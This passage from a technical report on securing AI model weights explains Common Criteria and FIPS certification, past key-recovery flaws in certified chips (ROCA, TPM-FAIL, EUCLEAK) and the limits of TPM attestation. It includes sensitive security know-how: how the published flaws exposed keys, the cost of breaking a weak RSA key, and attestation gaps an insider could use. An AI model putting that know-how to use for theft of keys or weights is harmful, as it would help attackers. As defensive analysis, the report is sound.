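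The window of opportunity also depends on how many samples of the product the attack uses up. An attack that scores up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more "Beyond High".

A product fails if a working attack scores within the range its grade should cover. For example, if a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluators break the product with a 21-point attack, it fails, although it could have passed at AVA_VAN.4.

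The methodology's example for the bottom of the scale is a terminal protected by a numeric code. The shortest codes have four different digits, and excluding 14 simple sequences leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks after six wrong attempts, but its counter resets every five minutes, so an attacker can try 60 codes an hour and would need about 42 hours on average to find the right one. A layman could do this within days using standard equipment, and the attack scores one point.

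At the highest grade, AVA_VAN.5, a product can pass with a known weakness if exploiting it takes at least 25 points. Evaluators record this as a "residual vulnerability". At lower grades, they may not look for the harder attacks. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, explains that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. If the report on such a product lists no serious weaknesses, that is little evidence that the product would withstand a skilled team.

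The points are rough. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for different technologies. But evaluators who use them must justify their judgement factor by factor, which is better than an unexplained verdict of "secure".

### A state's team on the same scale

Now take an attack that needs everything a large, well-funded team can offer.

| What the attack needs | Points |
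|---|---|
| More than six months | 19 |
| Experts in several fields | 8 |
| Several kinds of bespoke equipment | 9 |
| Design information that only a few individuals hold | 11 |
| A month or more of access | 10 |
| **Total** | **57** |

This is the highest score possible, while AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade, covers attacks only up to 24 points. Time and expertise alone account for 27. Even a single expert who spends seven months on a product, with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, scores 25 points, which is above that limit.

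RAND defines its OC3 class, which includes crime syndicates, as ten experienced professionals working for months. Experts in several fields (8 points), four months (13) and specialised equipment (4) also add up to 25. So on the general scale, the top Common Criteria grade covers only part of OC3. The scale doesn't distinguish OC4 from OC5, because it adds no points for time beyond six months or for more than a handful of experts. The thousand people working for years in OC5 would score the same as a small team of experts in several fields working for seven months.

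Such a team might still fail against a given product, but the laboratory did not have to show that it would. The score rates the attack, not the attacker, so a state would also use a 12-point attack if it found one. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is evidence that competent people looked for easier attacks and found none that worked, which may force even a state to use more resources or find a way around the product.

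The score can also overstate the difficulty for insiders, because it counts secrecy as an obstacle. An attack that takes an expert (6) a month (4), with specialised equipment (4) and critical design information (11), scores 25, so a product with this weakness could pass AVA_VAN.5. But for an engineer at the vendor who already has the design information, the remaining obstacles add up to only 14 points.

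Security chips and HSMs have their own scoring rules, so their totals can't be compared with totals under the general rules. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, presents the smart-card rules alongside the general ones. The smart-card rules score finding an attack separately from repeating it on another card. Spending more than four months earns 6 points in the first stage and 10 in the second. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the scoring rules for HSMs and similar devices and covers invasive physical attacks.

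These specialised evaluations can provide some of the side-channel evidence that FIPS 140 leaves out. Common Criteria evaluators must consider attacks that monitor a device, and the methodology lists power-analysis tools as specialised equipment. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is therefore better evidence that an HSM can resist an attacker who gets physically close to it. The ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws, later found in certified security chips, show that this evidence is not conclusive.

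### Whose certificates count where

Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement fully recognize one another's certificates at EAL1 and EAL2, and up to EAL4 if the certificate is based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which an international group develops. For recognition purposes, they treat any other certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2. For example, the arrangement doesn't require the US government to rely on the extra scrutiny behind a French EAL6+ chip certificate, even though the chip is equally secure in both countries.

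The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, a vendor's guide. Vendors had been choosing their own requirements, so two similar products at the same level could have met quite different ones. NIAP now requires exact conformance with its approved profiles. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* adds that a profile must cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product, which makes it harder to certify only a convenient part of it.

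This makes US evaluations easier to compare and repeat, but somewhat less thorough. The network-device profile, for instance, requires only AVA_VAN.1. In September 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* raised concerns about the US process that had emerged during an audit of the Defense Department's response to vulnerabilities in Ivanti's remote-access products.

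The EU has kept the higher grades. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets two levels for the EU's Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC: "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. The EUCC has replaced the separate national schemes. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, those schemes could not issue new certificates from the start of March 2026.

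"High" therefore covers a wide range of resistance. At AVA_VAN.3, it means resistance to attacks of up to 13 points, and at AVA_VAN.5, up to 24 on the general scale. Buyers should check the AVA_VAN grade, which the EU requires on any label the product carries. Laboratories can normally award the top two grades only to smart cards and similar chips, to devices in protective enclosures such as HSMs, or under specially listed profiles. Other products need an exception approved by a national authority.

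Patching can conflict with certification in the EU scheme, as it does under FIPS 140. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), in force since 29 December 2025, small changes need only a maintenance procedure, but fixing an exploitable vulnerability is an example of a "major change" and should lead to re-evaluation. The same amendment requires ENISA to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate in English.

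### Which parts of an AI data centre have certificates?

A July 2025 copy of Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* listed 1,794 products. Of these, 708 were smart cards, chips and related devices, 257 were multi-function devices (the category for office printers and copiers), 237 were network products, 39 were operating systems and 30 came under "trusted computing".

TrustCB's *EUCC certificates* and atsec's *Common Criteria certificates* add more recent examples to the official list.

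| Part | Example | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chip, as in a smart card | NXP JCOP platforms | EUCC high, EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 |
| TPM | STMicroelectronics ST33KTPM2A | EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 |
| Router | Huawei ATN series | EUCC substantial, EAL2+ |
| Network switch | Alcatel-Lucent OmniSwitch | US protection profile |
| Server management | Cisco Intersight Virtual Appliance | EUCC substantial, EAL2+ |
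| Operating system | SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP7 | German certificate under a protection profile |
| One-way network link | Fox-IT data diode | EAL7+ |

HSMs have several profiles. One, EN 419221-5, is among the few that the EU lists as certified at AVA_VAN.4 or 5. It is for modules used in electronic signatures and other trust services, so a company that uses such an HSM to protect the master key for its weights should check that the certificate covers that use and configuration.

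None of the certificates described here covers an AI accelerator, the component that holds the decrypted weights during inference. The official statistics have no category for accelerators, and the EU's current lists of protection profiles include HSMs, TPMs, smart cards and TEEs but no accelerators. A certified accelerator could still exist, because the statistics also include 294 "other devices". A buyer can find out by asking the accelerator's vendor for a certificate number and a security target.

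A wider survey supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than its main figure suggests. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) collected 84 hardware-security standards and classed only 12 (14 percent) as applicable to GPUs. However, AI tools did much of the searching and sorting, and another 47 standards were not tied to any kind of processor, so some of those may also apply to GPUs.

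A certificate's category may not match the buyer's concern. For example, Pure Storage's FlashArray storage systems received a two-year US certificate in December 2025 under "network and network-related devices", according to sec-certs, a searchable collection of certification records. A company that plans to store weights on a FlashArray should check whether the evaluators examined the encryption of stored data or mainly the array's behaviour on a network.

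### Why certified parts do not make a certified system

An employee who obtains the data key with an ordinary request can still steal the weights, even if more parts of the system are certified. A certified operating system gives an authorised administrator access to the decrypted file, and certified switches forward it to an outside address if someone has configured them to. Every certified part does what its security target describes throughout the theft.

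Each laboratory examined one product and made assumptions about the rest of the data centre. The security target for an operating system may assume that the hardware is sound, and the one for a switch assumes that administrators are honest. The bodies that issue these certificates don't check whether the assumptions made for one product are true of the others, or whether the company's access rules make sense for the data centre as a whole.

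A high rating for one component doesn't make up for a low rating for another. If getting the key out of the HSM takes 25 points and taking over the server that uses the key takes 12, a thief will attack the server. Combining flaws may be easier still. The Common Criteria methodology notes that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating together, since one can make another easier to exploit. Evaluators can look for such combinations within a product, but an attack that runs from a switch to a server to an accelerator involves products from several vendors. GlobalPlatform lists multi-part attacks among the things that current scoring has "not really considered".

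Common Criteria has a method for building one certificate on another. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory examines a product together with an already certified product it depends on, such as a payment application on a certified chip. EU rules require the laboratory that evaluated the chip to share the relevant information with the one evaluating the combination. This works well for two closely matched layers that change slowly, but a frontier developer's data centre has parts from many vendors, some of them uncertified, and its engineers update them constantly.

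The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs a programme that lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products, and publishes reference designs and a list of approved parts for it. According to NSA's *CSfC Components List*, some parts must meet requirements beyond those for an ordinary US certificate, and customers remain responsible for choosing parts that provide what the design needs. An AI company could likewise first design the whole path its weights take, then use certificates as evidence about individual parts of it.

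## How have certified products failed?

Between 2017 and 2024, four flaws became public in security chips and login tokens that held FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificates. Each flaw let an attacker work out a private key that the device was supposed to keep secret.

A device can give its public key to anyone. It uses the matching private key to sign messages or to decrypt data that others encrypted with the public key. The RSA method can both encrypt and sign, while the ECDSA method, which uses elliptic curves, can only sign. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh random number, and an attacker who learns even part of the number used in each of several signatures may be able to calculate the private key.

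| Case | Certificates | Time unnoticed | What an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+, or EAL4 for a TPM | At least five years | The public key and computing time |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria | About a year after a 2018 certificate | Timings of the chip's signatures |
| YubiKey FIPS (2019) | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Nine months after validation | Several signatures made just after power-up |
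| EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria with AVA_VAN.4 or 5; FIPS 140 for some products containing the chips | About 14 years | A few minutes with the opened device, and about €10,000 of equipment |

### ROCA: weak keys from a certified chip

An RSA private key comes from two large prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from that product. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) explains that a library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated primes with a particular structure, which made them easier to guess than random ones. Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page.

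An attacker didn't need to touch the device. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* cites the researchers' estimates that one processor would take under 45 days to break a 1024-bit key and about 50 years to break a 2048-bit key. The work can be split, so 600 processors could break the longer key in about a month. The problem affected only keys that the library had generated. Infineon said its functions for encrypting, decrypting and signing were unaffected.

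A weak key still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so a test that only compares outputs with known answers would not reveal the weakness. A tamper-resistant casing doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker needs only the public key.

SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected millions of products. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) cites a news headline that put the number of Estonian identity cards at 750,000. Estonia suspended its cards, although state officials had seen no evidence of identity theft. Microsoft, Google and several computer makers released updates, and CERT-EU advised owners to replace weak keys and devices.

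The certificates did not help Estonia find out in time. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an Austrian organisation's incident report went to all EU members in June 2017. It named two vulnerable certified products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards. Janovsky and colleagues followed references from the two products' certificates to two Infineon chips, and from those to over a hundred other certificates. None of these covered the Estonian card, because it used a different certified chip with the same library.

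### TPM-FAIL: signatures that leaked through timing

A TPM's signed record of what a computer loaded is useful only if nobody else can produce the signature. *TPM-FAIL* (2019), by Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, showed that the time several TPMs took to sign with ECDSA revealed information about the private key. One of these TPMs was an STMicroelectronics chip with both a FIPS 140-2 validation and a French Common Criteria certificate. The paper named one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later found six that matched the vulnerable firmware.

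Minerva, a related group of flaws published in the same year, shows how a certified part can fail inside a certified product. It affected the Athena IDProtect smart card, which used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel. The library's security target described a secure set of elliptic-curve functions and a fast set without protection against power analysis. The researchers who found the flaws thought the card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. The library's public documents included the warning, but the card still passed its own evaluation.

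### The YubiKey whose self-test weakened it

YubiKeys are small devices that people plug into a computer to log in. Their maker, Yubico, sold a separate FIPS series to customers who needed validated cryptography. These keys tested themselves whenever they powered up, as FIPS 140 requires. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), the tests left predictable data in the memory that held random values, and the first operations afterwards used that data.

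In Yubico's validated product, up to 80 of the 256 bits in the random number used for an ECDSA signature could be predictable, and an attacker with several such signatures might be able to recover the private key. RSA keys could also have up to 80 predictable bits, but those keys are at least 2,048 bits long, and Yubico did not think they were in imminent danger. Yubico's other products did not have the flaw, so the validated version was weaker than the ordinary one, as 808bits points out. The flaw came from Yubico's firmware mishandling data left behind by tests that the standard required.

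Thousands of US federal employees used the keys every day, according to Schneier on Security's *Yubico Security Keys with a Crypto Flaw* (2019). Yubico found the flaw itself in March 2019, knew of no attacks that had used it, and offered replacements. Its advisory suggests that certification did not entirely hold back the replacements, because Yubico had been shipping the corrected firmware since 30 April and said on 13 June that the new certification was still in progress.

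### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about 80 evaluations

Roche (2024), of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, found another timing flaw in Infineon's library, described in *EUCLEAK*. The duration of one step of ECDSA signing depended on the secret random number, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed that duration. An attacker needed to open the device, measure it for a few minutes, and then spend up to a day on calculations. Roche counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the affected chips and library between 2010 and 2024, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

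Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5 and found strong evidence that it would also work on Infineon's TPMs. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) confirmed that the flaw affected older YubiKey 5 models and the company's small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, including the FIPS versions of both. Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, but most chips already in use can't receive a new library. Yubico switched new products to its own library. It rated the flaw "moderate" and did not set up a replacement programme, because an attacker needs physical possession of the device and an owner can cancel a lost one. NinjaLab advised people to keep using affected YubiKeys for logging in, since going without one would be riskier.

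Germany's certification body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said that official German identity documents did not use Infineon's chips and library together, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

### What happened to the certificates?

NIST revoked the validation of the flawed YubiKey firmware. NIST's public record, *Certificate #3204* (2018), gives the reason: "The firmware versions have a security flaw."

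Common Criteria records are harder to interpret. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that, after EUCLEAK, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected firmware. For some other chips, the new certificates cover both corrected and older versions of the elliptic-curve library. In October 2024, BSI (2024) recertified a smart-card chip at EAL6+ with a choice of three library versions (3.03.003, 3.04.001 and 3.05.002). Roche's 2025 conference talk *EUCLEAK* lists the first two as affected and the last as new. In July 2025, BSI (2025) certified another chip at EAL6+ until July 2030, with one library version that Roche lists as affected and one new version. Roche's talk labels nine recent AVA_VAN.5 certificates "Vulnerable ECC Library".

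This doesn't necessarily mean BSI overlooked the flaw, because the certificates are valid only if product makers follow the evaluated instructions, which may restrict how they use an older library. A product that never signs with ECDSA may not be exposed. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate number alone which library is in a product, and has to ask the vendor. BSI (2026) has since recertified the first of these chips under the EU scheme.

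BSI's reports also require a certificate's owner to tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability found after certification. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, where other certifications or a customer's risk management depend on the result. The 2025 report says that BSI may revoke a certificate if an exploitable vulnerability becomes known. That sentence does not appear in the same passage of the 2024 report.

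A vendor that makes minor changes to a certified product can obtain a "maintenance update" without a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public before the product was first certified, three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Several updates included the claim that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation, but the reasoning was in a confidential report.

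The early withdrawal of a certificate is a poor sign that the product was insecure. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, probably because they were withdrawn early. Only two belonged to products with a publicly catalogued vulnerability. The official records don't explain why a certificate ended, so a customer can't tell whether the reason was a security failure or a commercial decision.

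### Do higher grades mean fewer flaws?

To estimate how often certified products fail, Janovsky and colleagues used a program to match 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates with the US government's vulnerability database. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5 percent) and 274 of the archived ones (7 percent). These are minimum figures because the database is incomplete and the program could match only some products.

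About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. Some of those products may already have contained a fix, but the public documents often don't say which patches the vendor had applied. The most common types of flaw, such as buffer overflows (writing more data into a piece of memory than it can hold), were similar to those in open-source software.

The study then compared assurance grades with the number of vulnerabilities discovered while the certificates were valid. It used a rank correlation, in which 0 means no relationship and −1 means that a higher grade always goes with fewer vulnerabilities.

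| Grade | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products with higher grades had only slightly fewer known flaws, but their flaws tended to be less severe. Closer evaluation may have removed the worst mistakes. Vendors may also seek high grades for simpler products, which have less room for serious mistakes, and the study can't separate these explanations.

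The findings are also limited because the matching program treated every part of a product as certified, even if the evaluation had covered much less. Evaluators of one network camera, for example, had assumed that no attacker could connect to its local network. The analysis of grades also left out smart cards, the category closest to the chips that protect keys, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The program found only two distinct smart card vulnerabilities, ROCA and a 2021 flaw in NXP chips, across 23 certificates. This low number reflects the lack of reporting and is weak evidence that the cards are secure.

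A later study, *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products*, examined almost 6,000 certificates to determine how often a reference to another certificate means that one product depends on the other. Knowing this would make it easier to trace which products the next flaw like ROCA affects.

### Do evaluators miss what matters, or are the remaining flaws just expensive?

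ROCA is the best evidence that evaluators miss serious flaws, because generating keys is a central function of a security chip and the flaw let a remote attacker recover private keys at a moderate cost. EUCLEAK also reflects badly on the evaluators, because they had the library's source code, while Roche had to infer how it worked from measurements.

But the 80 evaluations were not all fresh examinations, so counting each one as a separate failure exaggerates the problem. BSI's 2024 and 2025 reports both state that the laboratory reused specific results from the chip's previous evaluation, and the same laboratory carried out both recertifications. Janovsky and colleagues add that vendors pay the laboratories, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and that outsiders can't repeat the tests because the details are confidential. Under these conditions, a mistaken judgement can survive several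 renewals.

EUCLEAK was hard to find. Roche's project took two years, with long pauses, and he gave it up at one point. That much expert work could exceed the AVA_VAN.5 limit on the general scale, although smart-card chips have separate scoring rules. The difficulty doesn't excuse the laboratories, because evaluators with the source code would have needed less time.

The high cost of finding a flaw also protects a product only until someone finds it. Roche's attack then needed only a few minutes of access and about €10,000 of equipment, which is well within the budget of RAND's OC3 attackers. Others could also build on the published work. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group took up a request in late 2024 to reproduce the attack. A state that had found the flaw in 2012 could have used it secretly for twelve years.

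The expense argument therefore holds up reasonably well for attacks that require physical access, but badly for ROCA. A certificate from a demanding evaluation is a good reason to expect that a casual thief can't get the key out of a stolen chip, but a weaker reason to believe that the chip's cryptographic code has no serious mistakes.

### What would such a flaw mean for wrapped weight keys?

When an HSM's master key wraps the data key for the weights, the damage from a flaw in the HSM depends on the type of master key.

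None of the four flaws would have directly revealed an AES master key, like the one in the AWS example, because they affected RSA key generation and ECDSA signatures. Losing some randomness would also do less harm to an AES key. A 256-bit key with 80 predictable bits still has 176 unknown bits, too many for anyone to search.

If an RSA master key had the ROCA flaw, a thief with a copied backup and the public key could calculate the private key, unwrap the data key and decrypt the weights without contacting the HSM, so the HSM's logs would contain nothing unusual. For a 2048-bit key, 50 processor-years (about 438,000 processor-hours) would cost around $22,000 at an assumed five cents an hour, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The thief could also have copied the backup years earlier and waited for someone to find a weakness.

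Flaws that expose signing keys threaten the weights less directly. To copy the elliptic-curve signing keys from a YubiHSM 2, an EUCLEAK attacker needs the device itself and a login with permission to sign. The attack does not affect the methods for logging in to the HSM. But if a key-release service trusts signatures made with a copied key, the attacker can forge the evidence the service requires. An employee's login token may be an easier target than the HSM. Someone who clones the token and has the employee's password can pose as them and request the data key in the ordinary way.

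A patch doesn't repair keys that the flawed device has already generated or exposed. The developer has to create a new master key on a sound device. The developer also has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, rather than just wrap the old one under the new master key, because a thief may already have unwrapped the old data key.

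## What does TPM attestation prove about the machine that receives the weights?

A key-release service must decide which machines may receive the data key for the weights. Stolen login details work from any machine, so the service also needs evidence about the machine itself. Attestation can supply some of this evidence by having the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM) sign a record of what the machine loaded at start-up.

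A valid TPM attestation is good evidence that a machine started with approved software. It is much weaker evidence about what the machine is doing an hour later, and it doesn't cover most of what happens on the accelerators, where the weights end up.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware starts a boot loader, which starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), which starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends this hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256 function, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash.

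The TPM folds each measurement into a platform configuration register, a small storage location inside the chip, using this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. If the register starts at zero and the firmware, boot loader and kernel have the measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register takes these values in turn:

- R₁ = H(0 || m₁)
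- R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂)
- R₃ = H(R₂ || m₃)

Software can read a register or add a measurement to it, but can't write a value of its choice. Only a TPM reset or a trusted process can set a register back to its starting value, according to *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specifications.

If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the firmware hashes the replacement before running it, so R₂ is already wrong when the attacker's code takes control. To hide the change, that code would need to find a later measurement that brings the register back to the expected R₃, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

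The chain has to begin with code that no earlier stage has measured, usually a small part of the firmware. An attacker who replaces this code can send the TPM the hash of the genuine firmware and then run something else. The TPM, which the profile calls a "passive device", would not detect this because it records whatever measurements the computer's software sends.

### Quotes, keys and sealing

A register holds only a final hash, so the computer also keeps an event log that lists each component and its measurement. Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) points out that the log needs no protection of its own. A verifier, the program that checks the evidence, can recalculate the final hash from the log and compare it with the value the TPM signed.

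Engineers call the signed statement a quote. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the TPM signs it together with a digest of the chosen registers. An attacker who recorded an earlier quote can't reuse it, because it contains the wrong nonce.

The verifier also has to know that a real TPM made the signature. Each TPM has an endorsement key, which identifies the chip, and the manufacturer can issue a certificate for it. This key normally decrypts instead of signing, so the TPM creates a separate attestation key to sign quotes. To link the two, the verifier encrypts a secret with the public endorsement key and names the attestation key it expects. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys. A platform certificate can link the TPM to a particular computer.

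A TPM can also seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the same TPM will decrypt it only while chosen registers hold specified values. If an owner seals a disk key this way, someone who starts the machine from a different operating system will not get it. Sealing needs no remote verifier. But an ordinary firmware update changes the registers too, so the owner has to plan for updates or risk being locked out.

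### A key server releases a weight key

Suppose a host has a copy of the encrypted weights, and a separate key server controls the data key.

1. The host starts up, and its TPM records measurements of the firmware, the boot loader, the kernel and the program that will load the weights.
2. The host asks for the data key, and the key server replies with a nonce.
3. The TPM signs the nonce and the registers. The host sends back this quote with the event log and the certificates.
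4. The server checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the log reproduces the signed register values.
5. The server compares every measurement in the log with its list of approved values.
6. If they all match, the server encrypts the data key to a key that this TPM will use only while its registers keep the approved values.
7. The TPM decrypts the data key, and the host uses it to decrypt the weights in its own memory.

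Step 6 guards against a relay attack, in which a thief's machine forwards the server's nonce to an approved host and presents the host's answer as its own. The thief would receive a data key that only the approved host's TPM can decrypt.

| If every check passes, the server has evidence that | It has no evidence about |
|---|---|
| A genuine TPM signed the quote after receiving the nonce | Where the machine is, or who can physically reach it |
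| The host started with approved firmware and an approved kernel | The accelerators' own firmware and settings |
| The loading program is an approved version | Undiscovered flaws in that program |
| The log contains every measurement the TPM received | Changes that no software measured |
| Only this TPM can decrypt the reply | What the host's operators do with the key and the weights afterwards |

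This is still an improvement on a password. The key server won't release the key to a thief who copies the encrypted file to a laptop, or to a technician who restarts the host with a modified kernel.

### What the measurements leave out

TPM measurements describe what a machine loaded. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* that a workload can pass its check at start-up and later load unauthorised code, pick up malware in its kernel or start sending data out, none of which a boot-time check would detect. Asking for another quote doesn't solve the problem, because the nonce proves only that the signature is new, and the signed measurements may date from a start-up months earlier.

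A program's hash doesn't change when someone discovers a flaw in it or when an authorised person misuses it. If the approved system lets administrators log in remotely, an administrator can copy the decrypted weights without changing any register. The developer can reduce this risk by approving only a system image with no remote login, and attestation can then confirm that the host started from that image. The protection depends on the image's design, which somebody has to review.

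The TPM's record largely excludes the accelerators. The host's firmware may measure start-up code that it loads from an accelerator card, but the accelerator also runs its own firmware in its own memory. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a computer can list the devices connected to it, but this usually doesn't provide trustworthy measurements of them, and it misses any device that doesn't respond. The accelerator therefore needs its own attestation, signed with its own key. The Open Compute Project, which publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has an attestation specification that covers both servers and the separate devices inside them.

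A TPM quote doesn't contain the machine's location. A developer can keep an inventory of which TPM belongs in which rack, but if someone moved the server to another building, its quotes would look the same. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that part of a machine's trustworthiness has to come from other sources, such as design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

### Who decides which values are correct?

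The approved list in step 5 contains reference values, the measurements that a verifier expects. The server maker supplies the correct hash of its firmware, the operating-system vendor supplies the hash of its kernel, and the AI developer has to supply the value for its own loading program. A server maker may also copy its suppliers' values into one signed list, in which case the verifier relies on the server maker to copy them correctly.

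These lists need constant maintenance. After a firmware update, a healthy machine fails the check until someone adds the new value. The old value may also stay valid. Trusted Computing Group explains that publishing a new list doesn't necessarily cancel the previous one, which other customers may still need. If nobody removes the old value, the machine will still pass after an attacker installs the earlier, vulnerable firmware.

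Anyone who can edit the list of approved programs can add one that copies the weights. An employee with this permission doesn't need to defeat the TPM, so changes to the list need at least as much protection as the keys.

Many companies leave the comparison to someone else. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic for everyone who relies on attestation to assess such complex evidence. Their *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, still a draft in June 2026, proposes a common format for reference values. If a cloud provider runs the verifier, the developer has to trust the provider's answer as well as the chip. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system. The developer makes that choice through the key server's list.

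### A certified TPM is not the same as a sound attestation

Trusted Computing Group (2024) gives two NIST definitions of "attestation" that are easy to confuse. The first is a digital signature over measurements held in hardware, which describes a TPM quote. The second is a statement that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met, which sounds more like a certificate. A vendor may have a certificate for its TPM, but that certificate covers the chip, not the quotes it later signs.

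The Trusted Computing Group profile for the TPM chip requires a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4 with three additions: stricter security at the development sites, a procedure for handling reported flaws, and vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.4. The TPM must therefore resist attacks rated up to 19 points on the general scale, including physical tampering and side channels. The evaluators also check that the TPM records measurements and signs reports correctly.

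The profile leaves several other conditions to the chip's surroundings:

- The computer must send the TPM genuine measurements.
- Whoever issues certificates for the endorsement and attestation keys must follow trustworthy procedures.
- The owner must install and configure the chip correctly.

The evaluation under this profile covers development and manufacturing only until the TPM maker delivers the chip to the computer maker, and it does not cover the finished server. A later firmware update can also replace the certified version with an uncertified one, although the profile requires the supplier to tell users about this.

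Step 7 of the example shows how a certified chip can be part of an unsafe design. The TPM has to pass the decrypted data key to the processor over a connection on the circuit board, which someone with physical access might monitor. Certified TPMs can encrypt these exchanges, but only if the host's software uses this feature.

The profile dates from December 2025, so buyers will see certificates based on older versions for years. For example, one certificate in sec-certs covers two Infineon TPMs that meet AVA_VAN.4 under the 2021 version, and it is valid until October 2029.

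A newer TPM can have a lower FIPS 140 level than the one it replaces without being weaker. Several TPMs reached Level 2 under FIPS 140-2, but Trusted Computing Group's *TCG FIPS 140-3 guidance for TPM 2.0* (2024) covers only Level 1, because FIPS 140-3 added authentication rules at Level 2 that the TPM specification at the time could not satisfy.

STMicroelectronics' *FIPS 140-3 Security Policy* for its ST33KTPM chips lists Level 1 both overall and for physical security, although another chip in the same family has a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5. A buyer should use the Common Criteria certificate as evidence of tamper resistance and the FIPS validation as evidence that the chip computes its algorithms correctly.

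The Trusted Computing Group also runs a certification programme. According to MRO Magazine's *Trusted Computing Group Announces PC Client TPM 2.0 Certification*, makers can use it to show that they have implemented the group's specifications securely and correctly, and products that pass go on a public list.

Many cloud customers get a virtual TPM, a program run by the cloud provider that behaves like the physical chip, so a certificate for the chip is no evidence about the virtual TPM.

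An attestation is reliable only if the chip keeps its keys secret, the measurements are accurate, the reference values are correct and the verifier checks everything in step 4. Certification mainly addresses the secrecy of the keys, and TPM-FAIL showed that even certified chips can leak them. A quantum computer able to break the profile's RSA and elliptic-curve signatures could also forge quotes. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports that the Trusted Computing Group has published requirements a TPM must meet before a vendor can call it quantum-safe.

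### Could a machine keep proving itself?

MITRE, an American organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has published a draft framework by Spina and colleagues for attesting machines throughout their working lives. The framework applies to workloads inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), but a machine with only a TPM has the same gap after start-up.

The framework collects evidence in three layers. The platform layer covers hardware and firmware, and the image layer covers the software that the machine loads. The runtime layer is new. At regular intervals, 60 seconds by default, monitoring software checks whether the kernel's important tables have changed, which programs have started, and which outside addresses they have contacted. If a check fails, or the machine stops reporting for two intervals, the key service withdraws the machine's access to keys.

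A minute may be fast enough to interrupt a bulk theft, because a ten-gigabit connection can carry only 75 gigabytes in that time, under 4 percent of a two-terabyte file. But this works only if the copying triggers an alarm. And a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the data key, which the developer can't take back.

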